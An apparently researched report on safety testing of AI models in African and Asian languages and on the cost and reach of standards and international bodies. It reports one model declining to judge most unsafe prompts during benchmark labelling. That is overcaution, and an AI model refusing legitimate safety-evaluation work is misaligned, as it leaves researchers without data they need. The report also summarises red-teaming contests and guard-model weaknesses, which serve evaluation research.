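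The Kiswahili figures suggest that a judge's performance on chatbot answers is a poor predictor of its performance on agents. But the two tests used different judges and procedures. In the first, annotators could see the judge's verdict, which may have swayed them towards it. In the second, the organisers kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

A high rate of agreement can also make a judge look more accurate than it is when most answers are safe. Japan's institute compared the judge with people on 400 Japanese answers from each model. People found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of these and none of the acceptable answers, so it agreed with people on 360 of the 400, or 90 percent, even though it missed nearly half of the unacceptable ones. For the second model, it flagged only 11 of the 30 unacceptable answers.

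Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of answers on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "unacceptable". For the first model, the judge said it for 41 answers and people for 81, so

pₑ = (41/400 × 81/400) + (359/400 × 319/400) = 0.737

κ = (0.900 − 0.737) / (1 − 0.737) = 0.62

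The second model's figure is 0.52. A perfect judge would score 1, and one that did no better than chance would score 0.

Model judges can do considerably better than this in languages with fewer resources than Japanese. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a model judge's safety ratings with those of native speakers and found kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. The judge and prompts differed from those used in Japanese, so these results can't be used to rank the languages. Still, a team should not assume that a judge will work in Japanese or fail in Hindi.

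Researchers have published few such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched titles and abstracts in a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned model judges. Only 33 of them used the judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, and four of those concerned safety or toxic content. Many of the 33 relied on a single judge.

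The judges' most common mistake in the ten-language test was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer, even though Farsi answers often explained first and declined afterwards. A rule for spotting refusals that works in English can therefore fail in a language where answers are structured differently.

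Some models sometimes give no judgment when asked to assess dangerous material. When Azime and colleagues were choosing a judge for AfriGuard, their test of African languages, Claude Fable 5 declined or failed to judge 71 percent of the unsafe prompts in African languages and 63 percent of those in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined or failed to judge 36 percent and 5 percent, respectively. A team that dropped the missing judgments would lose many of the cases it most needed to see.

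Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it labelled nearly everything. Human reviewers accepted 87 to 96 percent of its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, but did not check the other seven languages. The reviewers saw the judge's labels first, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had labelled from scratch.

### AfriGuard and the garbled answer

AfriGuard tries to avoid the problem of translated tests by starting from African situations. Azime and colleagues drew up ten categories of harm from company policies, an existing test and African policy papers. They then used Grok 3 to write roughly 500 scenarios for each language, set in the countries where people speak it. Three native speakers rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity. The raters approved almost all the scenarios in every language except Wolof, where they approved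 about 85 percent.

Each scenario has two safe prompts and two unsafe ones. One Swahili scenario concerns fake charities that claim to help refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In a safe prompt, the user asks how to register a charity there, and in an unsafe one, the user asks for help with the scam. A model cannot do well on such pairs by reacting to the topic alone. The prompts also exist in English, so researchers can change the language while keeping the situation the same.

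GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they handled the risk and on language quality. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
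| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The situations are set in Africa in both languages, so unfamiliar settings cannot explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only about two points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 44. Llama 3.1 8B is the kind of small open-weight model that a local team could afford to adapt.

A model's poor command of a language can also hide weak safeguards, as with the Qwen model that seemed safe in Hausa only because its answers were useless. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests, properly refuses 40, answers 40 with nonsense and helps with 20. An evaluator who counts only harmful help would rate the model safe on 80 percent of requests, even though it properly refused only 40 percent. If the developer then improves the model's Hausa, some of the 40 nonsensical answers could become useful instructions. The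 model would seem to have become more dangerous, but the first test had overstated its safety.

The ten-language test had the same difficulty. The Telugu annotator marked many answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. Hardly any of these answers said that the model did not understand Telugu, which the annotator thought would usually have been the most appropriate reply.

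### Guard models, large and small

Azime and colleagues also tested guard models on whether they could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ShieldGemma, a Google guard model with 9 billion parameters, averaged 53.1 percent in the African languages. Random guessing would have scored roughly 50 percent, since about half of the prompts were unsafe. The 27-billion-parameter version did worse.

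The researchers then trained their own guard with 270 million parameters, about a thirty-third the size of the smaller ShieldGemma, and it performed competitively with that model. This is encouraging for teams with little computing power, but the small guard had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same process as the test prompts, although the scenarios were different. It might do worse on messages from real users.

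A guard can also appear effective because it flags nearly everything. In the agent test, Canada's institute tried a small IBM guard, Granite Guardian, on the Telugu prompts. It flagged 96.5 percent of the 79 prompts about leaks of private information, and the institute suggested that such a guard could make up for the agents' weaknesses. But in 50 of those tasks, the user had asked for something legitimate. The guard must have flagged at least 47 of them, so a service that relied on it would have blocked nearly all the legitimate requests.

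### Tests gathered from the public

Local tests can also be crowdsourced. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, built its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from a contest it ran with Zindi, an African data-science platform. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave. The organisers checked the format, removed near-duplicates and had several models score each attempt out of 20, partly for cultural specificity. They then kept only the attempts that worked repeatedly, which left 4,216 tests.

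The filtering makes the tests useful for finding weaknesses. But at least one model has already failed each test in the collection, so a 30 percent failure rate would not mean that 30 percent of ordinary conversations go wrong. The organisers also used models as judges, whose mistakes in less familiar languages could have affected which tests were included.

Coverage is also uneven. Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo account for 78 percent of the tests, while Akan, a major language of Ghana, accounts for 3.2 percent. Tests for unsafe medical advice make up 7.7 percent of the total. If that share is the same in every language, about ten tests cover medical advice in Akan, far too few to measure how safe a Ghanaian health chatbot is.

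### How translation changes a test

Translators can make a prompt less dangerous by choosing a milder word. One English prompt in the ten-language test asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means to copy. A model that agreed to copy handwriting might still have refused to forge it, so the two versions did not test the same safeguard.

Names and places can also cause problems when test prompts are reused in another language. Some of the prompts came from a Japanese collection, and one asked in Telugu whether a pupil at a Japanese high school was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. One model mistook the pupil's name for part of the school's name, then refused to answer on privacy grounds. Even if the model had read the name correctly, evaluators would have learned little about how it handles questions about someone's caste, which are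 more likely in India.

Models also sometimes answer in a different language from the prompt. One model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. Another replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and to 42 percent in Mandarin. An English refusal may count as a pass, but someone who reads only Telugu cannot read it, and the test has partly measured the model's English safeguards. Users mix languages too, and Hindi speakers often use English words. The Farsi translators wrote formal Farsi, but people may chat with a model quite differently.

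The right answer to a test prompt can depend on local law. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts asked for help infringing copyright, including one about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in his work expired at the start of 2016, so giving a Canadian the text is lawful. In a country that protects works for 70 years after the author's death, the same answer would infringe copyright until the end of 2035. An evaluator who did not know where the user lived could fail a lawful answer or pass an infringing one.

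The most dangerous failures may come from ordinary phrases. At the February 2026 meeting that Digital Watch recorded, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a pregnant woman in Malawi whose waters have broken and who needs to go to a health facility. If she told a health service this in her own language, the literal English translation would be "I have thrown away water".

Suppose a chatbot, like the Kenyan farm-advice service, translates each message into English before replying. The language model then receives a message about spilled water and perhaps gives friendly advice on storing water. The answer contains nothing offensive or illegal, so a guard model would let it through. A model judge given the same translation would probably accept it too.

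A translated safety test could easily miss this fault. Suppose an English-speaking author writes "my waters have broken" and a translator puts it into the local language word for word. The chatbot could then translate it back into English, recognise the emergency and pass, although no Malawian mother would have used those words. The test would find the fault only if someone who knows how Malawian women describe labour wrote the question and a midwife decided that any answer without an urgent referral fails.

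### What tests can share

Much of a safety test can be reused across languages. The institutes used the same software, categories of harm and definition of an acceptable answer in all ten languages. When English and another language received different verdicts, more than 80 percent of the differences came from what the models had written rather than from how annotators applied the rules. This is good evidence that people in several countries can use one scoring guide. Even with the guide, however, South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions.

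Adapting a test's questions to local users makes it more realistic but makes its results harder to compare across languages. For the Hindi agent tasks, translators replaced M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service, with Airtel Money. They also changed some references to international bank account numbers to UPI, India's instant payment system. An Indian user would find these tasks more natural, but they were not always equivalent to the originals. If an agent did worse in Hindi, either the language or the changed task could be responsible.

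Evaluators can keep both advantages by dividing a test into two parts. One part would use the same questions everywhere, translated as closely as possible, and the other would use questions written by local people. They would report the two results separately. A health chatbot that scored 95 percent on the shared part and 70 percent on the local part would average 82.5 percent, which would hide the low local score that its developers most need to improve.

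| Part of the test | Can be common | Has to be local |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Broad categories of harm | Scams, health risks and prejudices that users actually meet |
| Questions | A core set for comparison | Wording from native speakers, including slang and mixed languages |
| Correct answers | The rule that an answer must be safe, relevant and understandable | The law, available services and when to refer someone for help |
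| Scoring | Separate counts of refusals, harmful help and nonsense | A check of any model judge against native speakers |
| Guard models | A duty to report both missed dangers and false alarms | Safe and unsafe prompts in each language |

Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's technology office told the February meeting that a single technical standard would not be sensitive to context. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft agreed that tests need local knowledge, but asked how anyone could produce them for thousands of languages and repeat them as products change. The division in the table reduces that work, but people must still write questions and check answers for every new language.

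A safety test may need several versions even within one language. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, pointed out that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very differently, though developers may treat both as speakers of Kiswahili. A team serving both cities could start with questions its users have asked, remove personal details, and have speakers from each city grade the model's answers.

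## What would make tools and standards usable by a small team

A team that has collected questions from its own users still needs software to run them, a way to score the answers, and a buyer or regulator who will accept the result. Free tools and a certificate that any organisation can apply for meet some of these needs. Six conditions determine whether a small team can use them, and the team can check these conditions before it spends much time on the tools or the certificate.

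| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Price | The full cost over three years, including renewals, model fees and staff time |
| Language | Test prompts and a reliable way to score answers in every language the users speak |
| Hardware | Whether the test runs on a computer the team already has |
| Licence | Permission to translate the material, change it and use it for a commercial product |
| Skill | Whether someone on the staff can finish a first test within a few days |
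| Recognition | A named buyer, funder or regulator that accepts the result |

A tool can be useless if it fails just one condition. A free English-language test that runs on any laptop does little for a service in Wolof, and a certificate that every ministry respects doesn't help a team that can't pay for the audit.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO and the IEC, two networks of national standards bodies, published the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in it, under nine objectives. An organisation using the standard must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, that impact too. It then follows a repeating cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. A certificate typically lasts three years, and auditors check every year whether the organisation still meets the requirements.

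For the Kampala company with the health chatbot, this would mean deciding who is responsible for the product, listing the ways it could hurt patients, recording what the company does about each one and reviewing those decisions regularly. Many small teams would benefit from this. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses, a certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

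According to Manimbo's *ISO 42001* (2025), the standard does not specifically require red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It does require organisations to keep assessing risks before and after deploying a system. A good auditor would probably ask how the company had tested its chatbot in Luganda. But if the company's risk assessment overlooked the language and the auditor did not notice, the company could still get its certificate.

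*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes pairing the management certificate with a second one for the product. That would fix the main weakness, but a small team would then have to pay for two assessments.

### The price of a certificate

The document is fairly cheap. ISO (2023) sells its 51 pages for 225 Swiss francs. The audit costs far more, and the published prices come from firms that sell certification or help companies prepare for it. Manimbo works for Schellman, an American certifier, and puts the first-year audit between the $20,000s and the $40,000s. Each of the next two yearly checks costs from $13,000 to more than $20,000. Over three years, that gives

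- Low: $20,000 + 2 × $13,000 = $46,000
- High: $40,000 + 2 × $20,000 = $80,000 or more

For a company with annual revenue of $500,000, this is roughly 3 to 5 percent of its revenue over the three years, excluding staff time.

Small organisations may pay less. ISMS.online estimates £8,000 to £15,000 for a British organisation with up to 50 staff, excluding yearly checks. Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* gives $7,000 to $20,000 for the first audit. Certifiers also charge for travel, which adds to the cost if the nearest one is on another continent.

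Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that nearly all the certifiers, their accreditors and the organisations certified so far are in the Global North. India has gone further than most Southern countries. It has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, and its accreditation body has begun preparing to accredit certifiers. When the British certifier BSI announced its accreditation in Britain and the Netherlands, it named six key markets, of which only China was in the developing world.

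Whether the certificate is worth the money depends on the customer. Manimbo says that some industries now include the standard's controls in the security questionnaires they send to suppliers, so a team that sells to large companies might recover the cost with one contract. A team that sells to rural clinics probably would not. The certificate also would not be enough to show that a diagnostic chatbot from the Kampala company met the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow a *harmonised* standard, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request, are presumed to comply with the matching parts of EU law, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not harmonised.

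### Who takes part in writing it

SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC committee, writes the AI standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists 17 officers for the committee, including one from China and one from South Africa. The rest come from rich countries, and the chair and committee manager are both American. Uganda, Rwanda, India and Ecuador are among the participating members, which can vote on drafts. But voting on a finished draft gives a country less influence than having its own experts in the working group that writes it.

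Sending experts to standards committees is expensive. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* reports on a survey of 116 national standards bodies. In 2024, the median body in a low-income country took part in three technical committees and sent one delegate to ISO's committee plenaries, compared with 70 committees and 58 delegates for the median body in a high-income country. Low-income countries made up 13.1 percent of participants in food and agriculture committees, but only 1.4 percent in information technology and related fields. The low-income figures cover only the poorest countries and leave out much of the Global South, including India and Brazil.

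ISO pays for some delegates from developing countries to attend meetings. MLCommons, an industry and research group that builds AI tests, says that its open working groups feed directly into the committee's standards and that anyone can contribute without going through the formal ISO process. This informal route could suit a small team with useful test data but no travel budget, although it would have no vote.

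### Paying to read the rules

When a law refers to a standard, people who must obey it may have to buy the standard to find out what the law requires. Critics consider this unfair in principle, and it is hardest on small companies, which may need several standards for one product. For example, ISO sells its guide to AI impact assessments separately from ISO/IEC 42001.

Standards bodies reply that somebody has to pay for the work. The World Bank notes that membership fees and sales support ISO's central secretariat in Geneva. If ISO gave its documents away, it would need more money from governments or companies, and the largest funders might expect more influence in return.

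In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profits access to harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. Their lawyers said the ruling would require "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", while the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC insisted that copyright still applied (Euronews, 2024). Little has changed in practice so far. KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?* reports that only 3,614 of 24,982 European standards are harmonised, and that the German standards institute, DIN, offers 446 of them free. DIN takes "access" to mean that people can read them online.

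The Commission interpreted the ruling as covering harmonised standards derived from international ones. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, says this interpretation has created considerable legal uncertainty. ISO and the IEC sued the Commission in December 2024. They argued that the Commission should have consulted them and considered separately whether the public interest justified disclosing international standards, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2025).

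A second ruling, in April 2026, went further by holding that people must have free access to international standards when an EU directive refers to them, as IBF Solutions explains. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation had challenged how the authorities measured cigarette emissions, which an EU directive tied to ISO methods. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reports that the EU would be responsible for the cost.

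Neither ruling makes ISO/IEC 42001 free, because the AI Act does not rely on it. European committees are drafting their own standards for the Act, some of them based on ISO texts, and the Kampala company may be able to read those without paying. The rulings also apply only to EU law, so if Uganda's parliament wrote ISO/IEC 42001 into law, companies there might still have to buy it. A government could avoid this by negotiating free access before it refers to a standard in its law.

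Free access would help, but it would save a team that wants a certificate only 225 francs on a process that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The audit is a much bigger obstacle for that team.

### Moonshot, Inspect and AILuminate

Three widely used testing tools are much cheaper. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, are open-source programs for running and scoring tests. AILuminate, from MLCommons, is a set of prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, with a grading system.

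| Condition | Moonshot | Inspect | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free, apart from computing or model fees | Free, apart from computing or model fees | Sample prompts free |
| Language | A team can add any; shared prompts exist in ten | A team can add any; most ready-made tests are in English | English at launch in 2024; French and a trial version in Chinese in 2025 |
| Hardware | Ordinary computer for hosted models | Ordinary computer for hosted models | Depends on the software that runs it |
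| Licence | Team may change and reuse the code | Team may change and reuse the code | Sample open; MLCommons keeps some prompts secret |
| Skill | Some technical setup, then a web interface | Python programming | Software needed to run and score the sample |
| Recognition | No certificate | No certificate | A grade, if MLCommons runs the official test |

Moonshot covers the same ten languages as the government institutes' 2025 test, including Kiswahili and Telugu. A developer in Nairobi can therefore start with prompts that Kenyan staff have already worked on, but a developer in Kampala still has to add Luganda. AILuminate's French version could help a team in Dakar if the team's customers use its product in French rather than Wolof. MLCommons keeps some of its prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass, but this also means that a small team can't reproduce an official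 grade by itself.

Model fees are seldom the main expense. Suppose a team runs 1,200 prompts on a hosted model, and each one uses 1,500 tokens, counting the prompt, the answer and the judge's verdict. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the run costs

1,200 × 1,500 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $3.60

In a language that needs three times as many tokens, it would cost $10.80. Reading all the answers, at one minute each, would take one person 20 hours. The free tools save programming time, but they don't supply people who speak the language and know the subject.

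### One laptop, six languages

How much can a team learn without spending those 20 hours? In September 2026, Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, described a test that anyone with a good laptop could repeat. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, tested Llama 3.1 8B in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog:

1. The researcher drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public English collection. Fifty were standard requests, 25 came with background text and 25 asked for copyrighted material.
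2. A free translation model, NLLB-200, put them into the other five languages.
3. Llama 3.1 8B answered in each language.
4. A small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

The whole test took about two hours on an Apple computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is a consumer machine but more powerful than those many small teams own.

Gaikwad dropped the copyright requests from the results because they measured ability more than safety. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request, but couldn't do so in Yoruba because its Yoruba was too poor. The other 75 requests gave these results.

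| Language | Standard requests, unsafe answers (of 50) | Requests with background text, unsafe answers (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The guard flagged 35 of 375 answers in the five other languages, or 9.3 percent, and none in English. Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 times if the true rates were equal. This figure probably overstates the certainty, because the 375 answers came from the same 75 requests and one badly handled request could fail in several languages. Still, the flagged rate was higher in all five languages than in English, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

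The test cannot show that the gap lies in the model's safeguards. No speaker of any of the languages checked the labels. If the guard wrongly flagged one safe answer in 20 outside English, about 17 of the 35 flags would be false. The translations could also be wrong. Gaikwad compared them with a second program's translations. Leaving out the requests where the two differed greatly changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 points. This is reassuring, but both programs could have made the same mistakes.

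False flags could make the true rates lower than the reported ones, so Gaikwad goes too far in suggesting that the reported rates be read as a lower bound. The suggestion is based on other researchers' finding that guards perform worse on prompts written for African settings. Errors that would make the true rates higher are also likely. The same Llama model wrote very poor African-language answers in AfriGuard, so some of its "safe" Swahili and Yoruba answers may have been nonsense.

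For a small team, the test works best as a cheap way to spot possible problems. If the number of flagged answers jumps after fine-tuning, the team knows where to send its human readers first. A low count is much weaker evidence of safety, especially in a language the guard handles badly.

### A routine for five people

Published proposals already contain most of what a small team needs, and the laptop test can supply part of it. Suppose the Kampala company has five staff and offers its health chatbot in English, Luganda and Swahili. A minimum routine could have six steps:

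1. **Describe the use.** The team writes down who will use the chatbot, in which languages, and which mistakes could injure someone. GIZ's free assessment guide can help with this.
2. **Prepare two sets of questions.** One is a shared set of 75 harmful requests, with speakers correcting the translations. The other is a set of 50 local health questions whose correct answers a nurse or midwife has approved.
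3. **Test in every language served.** The team runs both sets on the original model and on its own version, and counts harmful answers, refusals and nonsense separately.
4. **Have speakers read a sample.** Two people per language read 100 answers without knowing which version wrote them. The team uses their verdicts to check the guard model.
5. **Test again after every change.** This includes any new fine-tuning and, for a hosted model, any update by the provider.
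6. **Log incidents.** Users need an easy way to report bad advice in their own language, and someone has to review the reports every month.

Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend the blind reading and the tests in every language after fine-tuning. The hours below are estimates based on four minutes to correct each translated request and a minute and a half to read each answer. Nobody has timed the full routine.

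| Task | Hours before first release (estimate) | Hours after each model change (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use and the worst mistakes | 6 | 1 |
| Write local questions and agree on the answers | 16 | 2 |
| Correct 75 translated requests in two languages | 10 | 0 |
| Set up and run the tests | 4 | 2 |
| Read 100 answers in three languages, twice each | 15 | 15 |
| Check the guard and fix faults | 8 | 4 |
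| Set up the incident log | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **62** | **24** |

With three model changes in the first year and two hours a month on the log, the company would spend

62 + 3 × 24 + 12 × 2 = 158 hours

That is less than 2 percent of the working time of five full-time staff. The figure could easily double if the first test finds serious faults. The company might also have to pay outside readers, since a team of five may not include two good speakers of each language. Sharing test questions with other teams would reduce the work before the first release, but every team would still have to read its own model's answers.

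### What the routine would miss

The sample is too small to find rare mistakes. If readers find no dangerous answer among 100, the highest true rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent level satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a month could therefore pass the test with no failures and still give nearly 300 dangerous answers a month. A product that recommends doses needs a much larger test.

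The routine also uses single questions, but patients often have long conversations. Gaikwad cites a study in which an automated testing method found up to 195 percent more safety failures in longer non-English conversations than in single English exchanges.

Some harms will be missing from the list because nobody on the team thought of them. Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen, which manufacturers had calibrated mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal. The laptop test has the same weakness, because translating an English list of harms into Yoruba does not add harms specific to Nigeria.

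An incident log can record some problems that the tests miss. It is especially useful for teams outside the English-speaking world, because the main public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. But a short log does not prove that a product is safe. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that an organisation can receive fewer complaints by making it harder to complain.

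Finally, the company would be judging its own work. To check the results, a buyer could ask to see the questions and the readers' verdicts, and pay someone else to repeat a few of the tests.

### Does a lighter standard mean weaker protection?

Patients in Lisbon would get a diagnostic chatbot that had met Europe's rules for medical devices, while those in Kampala would get one that its own makers had checked for 62 hours. Critics can reasonably call that a second-class standard for poorer people. It could also give a government an excuse to delay stronger rules.

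A small team can keep shorter records and use cheaper tools without accepting a higher rate of injuries. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends scaling procedures to the severity of the risk, the number of people affected, how easily someone can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data is. But it says high costs alone should not excuse anyone from the minimum safeguards for fundamental rights.

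On that view, the routine might be enough for a chatbot that explains clinic opening hours, but it would be only the first stage for one that suggests treatments. If the company can't afford to test whether its chatbot recommends dangerous doses for children, it can find a funder to pay for the test or program the chatbot to send every question about doses to a nurse.

The company should also publish what it tested. Gaikwad wants anyone who releases a safety benchmark to state which languages, countries and uses it leaves out, and the same rule would suit a small developer. A clinic would learn more about the product from "tested in English and Luganda, 100 answers each, no dosing advice" than from a badge alone.

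## Which international bodies could spread a shared standard

A clinic in Kampala might accept a company's own summary of its tests, but a buyer in Nairobi or Lisbon would want to know that the tests followed a shared method. An international body could spread such a method if it had wide membership, some power to get developers to use it, money for those who can't pay, and practical tools to offer. Five bodies and agreements are plausible candidates, but none meets all four conditions.

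### The 118 countries outside every initiative

In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven major AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Only the G7 members were party to all seven. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) puts the number of countries outside every initiative at "fully a hundred", which is probably a loose rounding, since he was the advisory body's principal researcher.

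The 118 countries had no part in the seven initiatives, all of which were outside the UN, but they may have joined other AI agreements. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, for example, was open to all of them.

Participation in talks has grown since then. The 111 newcomers Guterres counted at the UN's July 2026 Dialogue can't be compared directly with the earlier 118, because a country can attend a meeting without becoming party to anything. A repeat of the 2024 count would also exclude the Dialogue because it is a UN event. Participation in testing has hardly changed, since the main intergovernmental testing network has the same ten members as in 2024.

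### The testing network and its ten members

That network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator.

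*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States remains a member, although it did not take part in the July 2025 test. India is not a member. Kenya is part of the Global South under any definition, and Singapore is under some.

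The Network's members agree on methods, but only a national law or a contract can require a developer to use them. Members also have their own aims. The American institute said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

The Network has produced more that a developer can use than any of the other four. Besides the joint tests, it completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, written for independent evaluators. The guide explains how to:

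- define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks;
- keep results comparable, by controlling both how the model produces its answers and how evaluators score them;
- draw out the best performance a model is capable of, so that a badly set-up test does not understate its abilities;
- keep logs and find faults in the test itself.

Three members published shorter papers alongside it. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole product, as most downstream developers need to do, instead of only the model inside it. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should disclose their aims and methods fully but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard.

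France's paper is the most useful for a small team, because it concerns testing with little time, computing power or expertise. It advises evaluators to first identify the decision the test will inform and the results that would change it, then to start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. If the Kampala company were deciding whether its chatbot should answer questions about children's doses, it could start by trying 50 such questions. If several answers were dangerous, it could block the whole subject and spend its remaining hours on other risks.

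The advice is free, but a team still needs staff and computers to follow it. AISI mentions no grants or computing power for evaluators outside the member institutes, and no plan to admit more countries. The members' next task is to agree on good practice for testing AI agents.

### The UN's panel, Dialogue and proposed fund

The UN has 193 member states, the widest membership of any candidate. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence without prescribing policy, and governments and others discuss that evidence at the Dialogue. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, the panel planned to hold its second in-person meeting in Barbados in November 2026, and the second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

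Neither can impose a test on a developer or a government. The panel could help spread a standard, though, by telling governments which methods have good evidence behind them. Its brief on models being less safe in many languages gives a health ministry a reason to demand test results in local languages from a supplier. But the panel does not write tests, so the ministry would still need to find one to ask for.

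On 23 September 2026, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the General Assembly that her country supported the capacity-building fund, which Jahangir and Hendrix still described as "proposed". Developers apparently could not yet apply to it, and it is unclear whether any government has paid in since. One reason for caution is that when governments discussed ambitious new AI institutions at a UN summit in 2024, Chesterman recalls, there was "no appetite and even less money" for them.

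Even a modest fund could make a difference to testing. If adapting a shared set of test questions to a new language cost $24,000, the hypothetical price used earlier, $5 million would pay for about 208 languages. Keeping those tests up to date would cost more, and testing would have to compete for the money with training, computing power and internet access.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

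Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Seven of the eight signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo (Fudan University, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

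After signing the agreement, countries must still ratify it. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China became the first to do so in November. Preparations for full operations were still under way, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Of the 37 members that SESEC lists, all except Russia, Belarus and Serbia are developing economies by UNCTAD's definition. The members include Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Kenya, but not India, Nigeria or Uganda. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40 percent by national population figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

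A Council will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The organisation has three priorities:

1. Help developing countries build AI skills through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
2. Match countries that need AI products with suppliers, and encourage open-source projects.
3. Support the UN's work on AI and development.

None of these would require a developer to test a product. But the founding agreement aims for safe and trustworthy AI, and the Council can set up working groups, so WAICO could later adopt a testing method. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) mentions 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries together with WAICO's launch, and these may be WAICO's most concrete benefit so far. It is unclear whether WAICO or the Chinese government will provide the places, or whether any of the courses will cover safety testing.

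Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans for WAICO with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They read each body's founding documents, scored how much weight these gave to several principles (0, 0.5 or 1), and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

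WAICO scored +2, the UN's panel and Dialogue 0, the testing network −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. The index measures balance, so a body can score high without ignoring safety. One that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1. The researchers note that they scored WAICO from a founding statement and several of the others from negotiated legal texts, and that bodies tend to promise more in early statements.

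They also found that the testing network had the narrowest membership of the 15 bodies and agreements. Of the eight led by Western governments and their partners, six put no emphasis on closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. WAICO was the only planned organisation that combined open membership with a focus on development and no requirement that members share political values.

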